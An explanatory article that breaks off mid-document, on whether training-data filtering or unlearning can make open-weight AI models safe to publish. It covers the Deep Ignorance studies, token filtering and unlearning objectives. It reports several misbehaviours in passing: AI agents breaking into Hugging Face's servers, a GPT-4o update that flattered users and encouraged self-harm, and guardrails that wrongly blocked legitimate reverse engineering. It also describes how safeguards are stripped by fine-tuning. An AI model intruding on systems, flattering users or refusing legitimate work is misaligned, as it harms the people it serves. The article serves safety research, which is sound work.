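# Can training-data control or robust unlearning make open-weight AI models safe enough to release?

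## What is proposed, and why published weights call for it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM series are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude is a closed-weight model, which users can send requests to but can't download. It runs on systems that Anthropic oversees.

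Anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model, and a little retraining removes most of the protections that developers add. Several research groups have therefore proposed publishing models that lack dangerous knowledge, such as the knowledge a person would need to make a biological weapon. One way to make such a model is data filtering, in which the developer removes material on the chosen topic from the training data. The other is unlearning, in which the developer trains the model on all the data and then changes it to remove that knowledge. Unlearning is called robust if undoing it takes a lot of resources.

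In July 2026 open weights became a political dispute in the United States. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models. The options included sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post that he opposes a ban and regards open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good", but that open weights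 are very hard to guard or monitor and that nobody can withdraw them. If developers could reliably publish models without the dangerous capabilities, much of this dispute would go away.

### From training to release

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words and word fragments. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence for this in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset, then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Pretraining a leading model takes large amounts of specialised hardware, but fine-tuning takes so little computing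 power that outsiders can do it at home. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) already observed this about the models of their day in *Self-Destructing Models*.

Suppose the developer hosts the finished model on its own servers, and a user asks for help with a toxin. A classifier, which is a smaller program trained to recognise forbidden topics, may block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse, and if it answers, a second classifier may block the answer. The developer also monitors traffic and can close accounts. In 2026 Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News. The developer can also withdraw a faulty model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model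 flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version.

Publishing the weights removes almost all of these safeguards. The classifiers are separate programs that run alongside the model, so anyone running the model on their own computer can leave them out. Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights, came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank image, and Henderson and colleagues cite a tutorial in which a user promised it could be removed in five seconds. Monitoring and account bans work only when requests pass through the developer's servers, and requests to a downloaded copy don't. The developer also can't recall the model. Users were downloading gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI cannot reach those copies. The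 UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the loss of these options as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

The tendency to refuse, by contrast, is stored in the weights and so travels with the model. But anyone who has the weights can change them to remove refusals. In 2026, Financial Times reporters did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation.

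Legal and commercial restrictions, the main ones of which Henderson and colleagues reviewed, offer only limited protection. A licence that forbids harmful use binds only people who respect it or whom a court can reach. Meta gave its early Llama model only to approved applicants, but the weights leaked. Export controls on chips can hinder pretraining but do much less to stop someone from adapting an existing model. Restricting access also requires every capable developer to take part, because a malicious user can switch to any open model of equal ability.

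*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, sorts the available methods into three layers: control of the training data, changes to the model's weights or internal representations, and guardrails around the deployed system. A developer who publishes weights can no longer enforce the guardrails. That leaves filtering the training data and changing the weights through unlearning.

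A developer could avoid the whole problem by keeping the model closed, but this disadvantages people with no bad intentions. AISI notes that organisations can run open models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them without fear that a provider will change or retire them, and that some safety research, including its own, needs access to weights. Safeguards on hosted models can also block legitimate work. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, Hugging Face staff used open-weight models for part of the investigation because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified their reverse engineering as an attack.

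### How far open models trail closed ones

How urgent this is depends on how soon an ability that first appears in a closed model appears in one that anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

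The four-month lag depends on that generous rule, and it grows to six months if an open model must score higher than the closed model it is catching up with. The true gap may well be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories do not always release their best systems.

AISI measured only cyber abilities, and in July 2026 it estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it had tested, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from just under seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The estimate therefore cannot be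 applied to biology, the subject of the best-known filtering experiments.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3 together and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, by then the top open model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind. All of these estimates are well under a year. If they hold, a developer who relies on hosted safeguards to contain a dangerous ability may have only months before somebody publishes a model with the same ability and no such safeguards. However, AISI does not claim that open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

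### Ignorance and suppression

Two models could give identical answers to every question today, including the same vague and useless paragraph when asked how to make a certain virus more transmissible. The first never learned the relevant virology because its developer removed it from the training data. The second learned it from thousands of papers, and its developer then trained it to answer as though it had not. Making a model stop showing knowledge that its weights still hold is called suppression.

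Asking questions cannot distinguish the two models, but the difference appears when a stranger downloads and fine-tunes them. The suppressed model still has the facts in its weights, so the stranger only has to train it to stop withholding them, and the training examples need not contain any facts about viruses. To teach the ignorant model those facts, the stranger must find enough of the right papers and pay to train the model on them, and a stranger who knows no virology may not be able to tell a good paper from a bad one. The two models therefore differ in the amount of data, training or money needed to bring each one up to the ability of a model with no safeguards.

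Kyle O'Brien, who led one of the main filtering studies, also writes that today's safeguards mostly suppress unsafe knowledge, which stays in the weights where fine-tuning can bring it out. EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models in that study, explains the intuition in its article *Deep Ignorance* that a model which does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one even if it never refuses.

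Filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge from a model that already has it, but a method called "unlearning" may only suppress it. The model's answers on the day of release are not enough to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal is older than the current generation of open models. Henderson and colleagues at Stanford suggested "self-destructing models" in 2022. They imagined an attacker who has a pretrained model and tries different procedures for adapting it to a harmful task. The developer's aim, which they called task blocking, is to find parameters that work as well as the usual ones on wanted tasks but are so hard to adapt to the harmful task that the attacker would rather start from scratch. The model might need many more examples to learn the harmful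 task, or more computation because it learns more slowly. Their method combined adversarial training with meta-learning, which trains a model with its later learning in mind. In a small experiment, the method largely kept a language model from being adapted to identify people's gender, while still letting it learn to classify their professions.

Work on unlearning took up the same aim for dangerous knowledge. A 2024 essay, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, argued for removing the information from the weights, with data filtering as the fallback if removal proved too hard. It warned that a large model may guess the filtered-out facts from the remaining data, and that the developer has to get the filter right the first time because experiments on small models are an imperfect guide to a big training run. Filtering has since become central to the discussion,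 largely through *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for which O'Brien, Stephen Casper, Yarin Gal and others pretrained models from scratch on filtered text.

Several groups advance the proposal. EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and AISI collaborated on *Deep Ignorance*, and Gal, its senior author, called safeguarding open models "a remaining massive challenge" in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*. *Open Technical Problems*, whose 22 authors include Henderson, O'Brien and Gal, puts curation of training data and tamper-resistant unlearning first among its research objectives. (Tampering means modifying a released model's weights or internal activations to undo its safeguards.) *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the policy researchers Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, names tamper-resistant designs and unlearning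 as promising ideas for a first line of defence, but grants that critics find them either damaging to useful abilities or easy to get around. OpenAI removed some dangerous material from the training data of gpt-oss. Amodei, in his post for Anthropic, mentions research on "modular training strategies" by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a possible way to make open models safer.

### The argument in five premises

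Few of these people claim that filtering or unlearning is sufficient by itself. EleutherAI, for one, wants filtering combined with other defences. But the question of whether either method could make a model safe enough to publish is easier to examine with the full argument written out:

1. Serious help with misuse depends on specific knowledge.
2. A developer can separate that knowledge from useful knowledge.
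3. The knowledge stays gone when a stranger retrains the model.
4. Supplying the knowledge while the model is in use does not restore the danger.
5. The developer can show all this before release.

Therefore the model is safe enough to release.

Filtering relies on the claim about specific knowledge. If a model helps an attacker mainly because it knows particular facts and techniques, removing that knowledge removes the help. If it helps mainly through general skill at reasoning, programming or planning, a developer would have to remove that skill, which is also most of the reason for publishing the model. The main source of help could easily differ between biological weapons and cyberattacks.

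A filter that is too broad removes material that doctors and vaccine researchers need. Some harmful abilities may be almost impossible to separate from useful ones, and Casper and colleagues give the example of offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. A filter that is too narrow leaves enough material for the model to work out the rest. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from innocuous text.

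Anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues state outright, so a developer can at most hope to make the work onerous. EleutherAI claims resistance to tampering but disclaims "robustness", hoping that resistance is enough against people who have little data. The premise that knowledge stays gone under retraining is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an attacker and a budget.

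A user can also give a model facts it lacks without retraining it, by pasting a textbook chapter into the prompt or connecting the model to a search tool. Here the disagreement is over how much of an expert's usefulness lies in facts that anybody could look up. Human experts search the literature of their own field better than novices do, so a model that lacks background knowledge may also make poor use of what it finds, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

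The demand for proof before release arises because developers cannot recall published weights. A company that hosts a model can repair a weakness it discovers after release, but it cannot repair copies that others have downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model must therefore anticipate what others will do to it, including with methods not yet invented. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes as a test before release.

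The conclusion leaves open what "safe enough" is measured against. Henderson and colleagues compare the published model with no model at all, so blocking succeeds if the attacker gains nothing by starting from it. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models already available and judged that it posed no "substantially" greater danger. That is a judgement of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already allow. The same model could pass OpenAI's comparison and fail Henderson and colleagues', and each developer currently chooses which comparison to use.

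## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training text

Training datasets contain too much text for any team of experts to read. *Deep Ignorance*, the most detailed public study of data filtering, started from about 410 million web documents. A filter therefore has to be automatic and use little enough compute to run on every document.

The researchers tried to remove proxy knowledge, meaning harmless facts that tend to occur together with dangerous ones, rather than real weapons knowledge. They defined proxy knowledge using WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with questions on subjects such as the airborne spread of bird flu in mammals and methods for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The test's makers also assembled 24,453 scientific papers that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. The filter was meant to remove text like the proxy papers and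 keep text like the general ones.

### A word list and a classifier

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* first checks each document against a list of terms. To build the list, the team gave 15,231 of the proxy papers to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which extracted scientific terms that are rare in ordinary writing and then checked whether each term, on its own, related to biological risk. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences across the proxy and general biology papers were in the proxy papers. Many of the 6,178 terms on the final list are very narrow, such as the names of individual virus strains, but the list also includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". Looking up fixed terms is fast and needs no specialised chips. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training data.

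Documents with two or more terms can go on to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, which differ greatly from other web text. The team therefore had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, articles and exams, and added roughly 75,000 web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B. The classifier splits long documents into pieces and scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain proxy knowledge. The team removed the whole document if any piece scored above 0.0105, a very strict threshold. At that threshold, the pipeline removed 5% of the documents in the final phase of training, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

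The team first trained each model on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English web text. In the final phase, called annealing, they trained it on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture, about half of it web pages and the rest academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked examples of following instructions.

Of every 1,000 documents in the annealing mixture, about 906 contain fewer than two listed terms and pass. The word list flags the other 94. The "strong filter" drops all 94, while the "weak filter" sends them to the classifier, which rejects about 50 and passes the other 44. The two filters differ only in the annealing phase. In the long first phase, both use the word list alone and drop about 84 of every 1,000 documents.

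Every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total, so the filtered models trained twice on a little of their remaining text. Under the weak filter, the team also replaced rejected documents with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, which kept the share of science in the training data about the same.

Building the word list and the classifier and running them over both phases added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and training one model took about five days on 128.

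### What the filtered models knew

A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without reading the questions. Random guessing gets 25% on a four-option test, but the team found that always picking the longest answer gets 46%. Three language models that saw only the answers scored between 50% and 55%. The team removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868 "robust" ones. It also built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. In this version, the team calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as its choice.

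All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and differed only in their training data.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, robust questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

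When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the robust questions, they still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing, compared with 18 points for the unfiltered model. The team speculates elsewhere in the paper that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain some of the remaining 9 or 10 points. Some may also come from biology that the filters missed.

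Filtering did little harm to general ability on these tests. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading-comprehension test, so it gives little reason to think that filtering improves a model.

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed exam-like text that a model learns exam-taking from. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions, screened with the word list. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap of roughly ten points between them remained, so the filtered model seems to lack the knowledge.

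In EleutherAI's article on *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers say they were surprised that removing around a tenth of the training text did so little damage. They came to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. That is a fair reading of the benchmark results, but the general benchmarks hardly test the specialised science that the filter removes.

### Retraining the filtered models

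The team then tested what happens when somebody trains the missing subject back into the released model, and compared filtering with two safeguards that a developer applies to a finished model. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the network that scramble its internal activity when it processes text on the forbidden subject. The second safeguard adds latent adversarial training to circuit breaking. The developer disturbs the model's internal activity to draw out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model against it. Before any tampering, both safeguards worked about as well as filtering, doing slightly better on the robust questions and slightly worse when the researchers scored the answers separately.

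The team fine-tuned all the models on the WMDP collection of proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. This is a demanding challenge because the test questions come from the same body of papers. *Deep Ignorance* lists earlier attempts to recover this kind of knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters, the longest of which ran for 3,000 steps.

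Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of this training, and the model's score returned to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models' scores also rose, but at the end of the full run they were still noticeably below the unfiltered model's starting score. The paper reports that filtering had a more than tenfold advantage over the other safeguards.

A second test used no biology. The team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, much as a company might fine-tune a model on its own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the articles weren't chosen to defeat it, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge the model still has and filtering keeps the model from learning it in the first place.

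Filtering did worse in one other test. When the team directly manipulated the models' internal activity, without retraining them, the filtered models got many more of the multiple-choice questions right. They did not improve when the team scored each answer separately, so the team suspects that the manipulation brought out test-taking shortcuts rather than knowledge of biology.

The paper says that 10,000 steps is not much protection. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. The team puts more hope in the difficulty of finding good data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous papers would presumably be harder to put together than a harmless one. But the $200,000 also paid for writing an exam, which an attacker does not need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database.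 The paper concedes that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a collection relates to the damage it can do.

The models were also small and not very knowledgeable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and its final score was 53%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scores 72%. So the experiment does not show what filtering does to a model that would otherwise know the subject well. The models handled only text and had no training as chat assistants. They answered test questions, but nobody asked them to plan an experiment or find the mistake in one, and nobody tested knowledge that would really help to build a weapon. The filtered models could also still use the missing facts when a prompt contained them.

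Filtering seems to work better against some kinds of harm than others. The same team examined a model with 1.7 billion parameters that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. It was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests than its unfiltered counterpart, and prompts containing a few examples of compliance worked more often on the filtered model. The researchers guess that a filter can remove precise facts, because these occur in only a small part of the training text, but can't remove a general tendency such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a request, because a model doesn't need precise facts for that.

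### Anthropic's experiment

Also in August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study compared pairs of models trained from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% and caused no significant drop in scores for general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose or code. Results in mathematics were noisy.

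O'Brien described these results as similar to his own. The two studies covered different subjects, but their results are closer when measured as a share of the model's margin above guessing than in raw points. The Anthropic model scored 33.7% before filtering, less than nine points above guessing, and filtering removed a third of that margin. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering lowered the score on the full WMDP-Bio test from 52.8% to 39.9% (strong filter) and 41.2% (weak filter), which removed 46% and 42% of the margin. Chen and colleagues reported results for only one size of model, which they called "medium" without giving a number. They did not try to retrain the filtered model, but named that as the next thing to study.

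Their most useful finding may be that a filter combining two accurate classifiers failed. They compared six ways of recognising harmful documents and rated all but the simplest, a search for listed names, by F1 score, which reaches 1 when a classifier flags all the harmful documents and no others. The large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition of harmful content, scored highest at 0.96. Running it on all the training text would have cost too much, so they scanned the text with a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the purpose, which scored 0.94. They then tried having Sonnet check what the small model had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filtering at all.

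Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents made the F1 scores misleading. They had no labelled examples from the real training text, so they tested the classifiers on passages that Claude wrote in answer to exam questions, which look different from real web pages. A developer who chose a filter by its F1 score here would have chosen badly, and would only have found out by training a model.

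Most developers publish much less than this. When *Deep Ignorance* came out, several companies, including OpenAI, had mentioned filtering their training data for safety. None had said exactly what it removed, how it found that material, how much there was or what effect removing it had. So if a company reports that filtering worked badly, outsiders can't tell whether the problem was the filter, the size of the model or the test.

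### Removing words and not documents

Both of these studies kept or dropped whole documents. If an article on greenhouse farming contains one sentence about food poisoning, dropping the article wastes the harmless text, and keeping it leaves the risky sentence in the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

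Someone first has to label the tokens in context, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They picked out 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, which they ran on the full training text.

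They tried two ways of using the result. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, which breaks up sentences but gives the model less to learn from. Removal was more effective.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models of 521 million parameters on text from which the filters had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods did the same damage to the models' knowledge of medicine, token filtering did less damage to their knowledge of biology. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, both methods lowered scores on two medical exams to about the level of guessing. The methods differed more on open questions about common health topics, where the token-filtered models' answers were about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered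 model's. One of these answers began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Document filtering reduced the correctness of answers less than token filtering did.

Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model when to decline. A developer may still want a filtered model to say that it can't help with medical questions, rather than give an answer like the one about bone cysts. After training on examples of such refusals, the token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

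A later comparison, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), was less favorable to token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with each filter and measured how little probability they assigned to the correct answers to exam questions. In the largest models, token filtering damaged medical knowledge about 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, but it also damaged biology knowledge about 2.3 times as much. They used only one setting for each filter at each model size, so this doesn't refute Rathi and Radford's broader comparison, but it does suggest that developers can't count on token filtering to be more precise.

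### Larger models

All the evidence so far comes from models much smaller than the ones people worry about, so it matters how the results change with model size. *Deep Ignorance* used one model size and Chen and colleagues reported only one, so neither study can show a trend. The two token-filtering studies can, but their results seem at first to disagree.

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. They measured this by how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, the figure was about 7,000 times less when they filtered out tokens and about 30 times less when they filtered out whole documents.

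Those figures describe the model as released. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the filtering in models of four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. With document filtering, this took 130,000 tokens for the smallest model and 100,000 for the largest, so undoing the filter took slightly less data in a model nine times the size. With token filtering, the number rose from 160,000 to 230,000, but most of the rise came at the largest size, where they had also increased the share of tokens removed from 15% to 20%.

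The two findings are compatible. A larger filtered model is further behind its unfiltered counterpart, but larger models also learn more from each example and so can catch up quickly. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to the computation spent on pretraining. They emphasise that filtering still held up better than RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representations of the chosen text towards random values. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Filtering therefore gets stronger with model size when measured by what a model knows at release, but there is much less evidence that it does once someone retrains the model.

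The result from Glarou and Jaggi is harder to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where 300 million tokens were not enough to undo document filtering. In their experiments, 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, were enough. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their vocabulary and standard way of presenting results, long before it has learned many facts. *Deep Ignorance* used WMDP-Bio, an exam that tests factual knowledge. The target was also easier to reach in the later study, because an unfiltered model with a billion parameters and about 20 billion tokens of training knows little medicine. An exam is the better measure of whether a model could help somebody. But nobody has run both tests on the same models at a realistic size, so the figure of 300 million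 tokens should not yet be taken as typical.

Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Where filters go wrong

The word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the labelled test documents that contained proxy knowledge. At that rate, a filter would miss 500 of 25,000 relevant papers on a subject. About nine in ten of the test documents with proxy knowledge were papers, or rewrites of papers, from the collection the team had used to build the list. Nobody has measured how many relevant documents the filter missed in the actual training text, because that would require labelling a large sample by hand. The list and the classifier were also made for English. This did little harm because the team's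 web text was in English, but a developer training on fifty languages would need a filter that works in all of them.

Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that when a filter is fairly accurate, even a slight increase in errors makes it considerably less effective. Their own best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious and relying on a large model to learn the useful material from what remains. This worked in their experiments, but the more they removed, the worse the models became at everything. Their labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a company training the world's most capable model has no better model to label its data.

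A filter may also keep text that teaches the forbidden subject without appearing to be about it. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from English training documents because a few of them quoted French sentences. Their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, but a developer wants to remove any text that makes the model better at medicine, and the two don't always match. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers added documents full of deliberately false biology to the final phase of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to dislodge than ignorance. In several tests, the models' scores on the proxy questions rose instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology had made the models better at guessing the answers. Even if that is the full explanation, they had not foreseen what the models would learn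 from the documents.

A filter also removes some science by mistake. *Deep Ignorance* prints random samples of what the weak filter discarded. They include a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid-19, an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting his code. Losing these matters little. But the filter also discarded a review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B, work on why the body rejects transplanted lungs, and an article on combining antibiotics against resistant bacteria.

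In the labelled tests, only 44% to 58% of the documents that the word list flagged contained proxy knowledge. More than a third of the test documents were on the target subject, a far higher share than on the web, so the figure for the real training text could be quite different. According to the paper, its filters probably removed a great deal by mistake, which is an engineering problem that better classifiers can reduce.

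Better classifiers would help with the basketball but perhaps not with the virology. The facts in WMDP-Bio are harmless in themselves. One question asks which viral vector can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapy researcher needs to know. A filtered model's failure on that question counts as a success in the study, but it would be a defect for a hospital laboratory. The general tests can't detect this loss, because the version of MMLU used to show that other knowledge is unharmed leaves out biology, and the check on neighbouring knowledge covers only high-school and college biology.

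Finally, a developer trains a model in several phases, each with its own data, and has to filter all of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, the annealing mixture needed more filtering than the web text because academic papers made up almost a quarter of its tokens. Even the examples for teaching the model to follow instructions contained relevant material, such as an exercise in summarising an article on Ebola and other deadly viruses. The team filtered this phase too, but it left out the training that turns a model into an assistant, so its results don't show what that training might bring back. The experiment with Wikipedia articles suggests that training on unrelated text is safe, but Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could use related text to put the removed material back fairly efficiently. They suggest doing so to make a full version for trusted users. Users of an open-weight model will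 also restore removed knowledge without meaning any harm. A virology institute that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own papers would restore some of what the developer took out, and if it published the improved model, anyone could download that version instead of the filtered one.

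## Unlearning after training, and why the knowledge returns

If a finished model contains dangerous knowledge, the developer would have to pretrain a new model for data filtering to help. Unlearning modifies the existing model and takes much less computation. Researchers have applied it with fewer than a hundred weight updates, a tiny fraction of what pretraining requires.

Unlearning came from privacy research, after new data-protection laws in Europe and California led researchers to look for ways to erase the influence of particular records on a trained model without retraining it. Ideally, the result would be equivalent to a model that had never seen the records. For dangerous knowledge, that ideal is a model trained on filtered data, so unlearning succeeds to the extent that it makes an ordinary model resemble a filtered one. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced WMDP-Bio, also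 set the harder task of removing a whole field of hazardous knowledge when the developer has a sample of documents on the subject but not the test questions.

### The objective

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains the material whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains material on which the model should perform as before. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, write the shared objective roughly like this:

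```
minimise over θ:   L_suppress(θ; forget set)  +  λ · L_retain(θ; retain set)
```

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The first term is small when the model does badly on the forget set, and the second is small when its behaviour on the retain set hasn't changed. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too low, the model loses much of its other ability along with the dangerous material, and if it is too high, the model keeps both.

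The methods differ mostly in the first term. The simplest, gradient ascent, lowers the probability that the model assigns to a text, whereas ordinary training raises it. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent keeps lowering it even after the text has become extremely unlikely, and only the retain term protects the rest of the model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the probability of a forget text x under the current model, π(x), with its probability under the original model, π₀(x):

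```
L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ( −β · log[ π(x) / π₀(x) ] )
```

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start, the two probabilities are equal, and NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. The push weakens as the ratio falls, and β sets how sharply it weakens. With β set to 1, the push is a fifth of its original strength when the text is nine times less likely than before.

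Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the later layers build on. RMU scrambles the hidden states at a chosen layer when the model reads text from the forget set. Its forget term, as Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give it in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, and its retain term, from *The WMDP Benchmark*, combine as follows:

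```
L_RMU =      average over forget texts of   Σ ‖ h(t) − c·u ‖²
        + α · average over retain texts of   Σ ‖ h(t) − h₀(t) ‖²
```

The sums run over the tokens t in a text. h(t) is the current model's hidden state for a token, and h₀(t) is the original model's. The vector u is a random direction, c sets how far to go in that direction, and the double bars with the exponent give a squared distance. The first term pushes the hidden state of every token in forbidden text towards the same meaningless point, c·u, whatever the text is about. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the hidden states for harmless text where they were in the original model.

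An earlier version of the method, called CUT, used a meaningful direction, computed by taking the model's hidden state for a prompt telling it that it was a novice at, say, penetration testing, and subtracting its state for a prompt telling it that it was an expert. With either direction, the objective only concerns what the model computes when it reads certain texts, and doesn't require the facts to be removed from the weights.

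### Training against a simulated attacker

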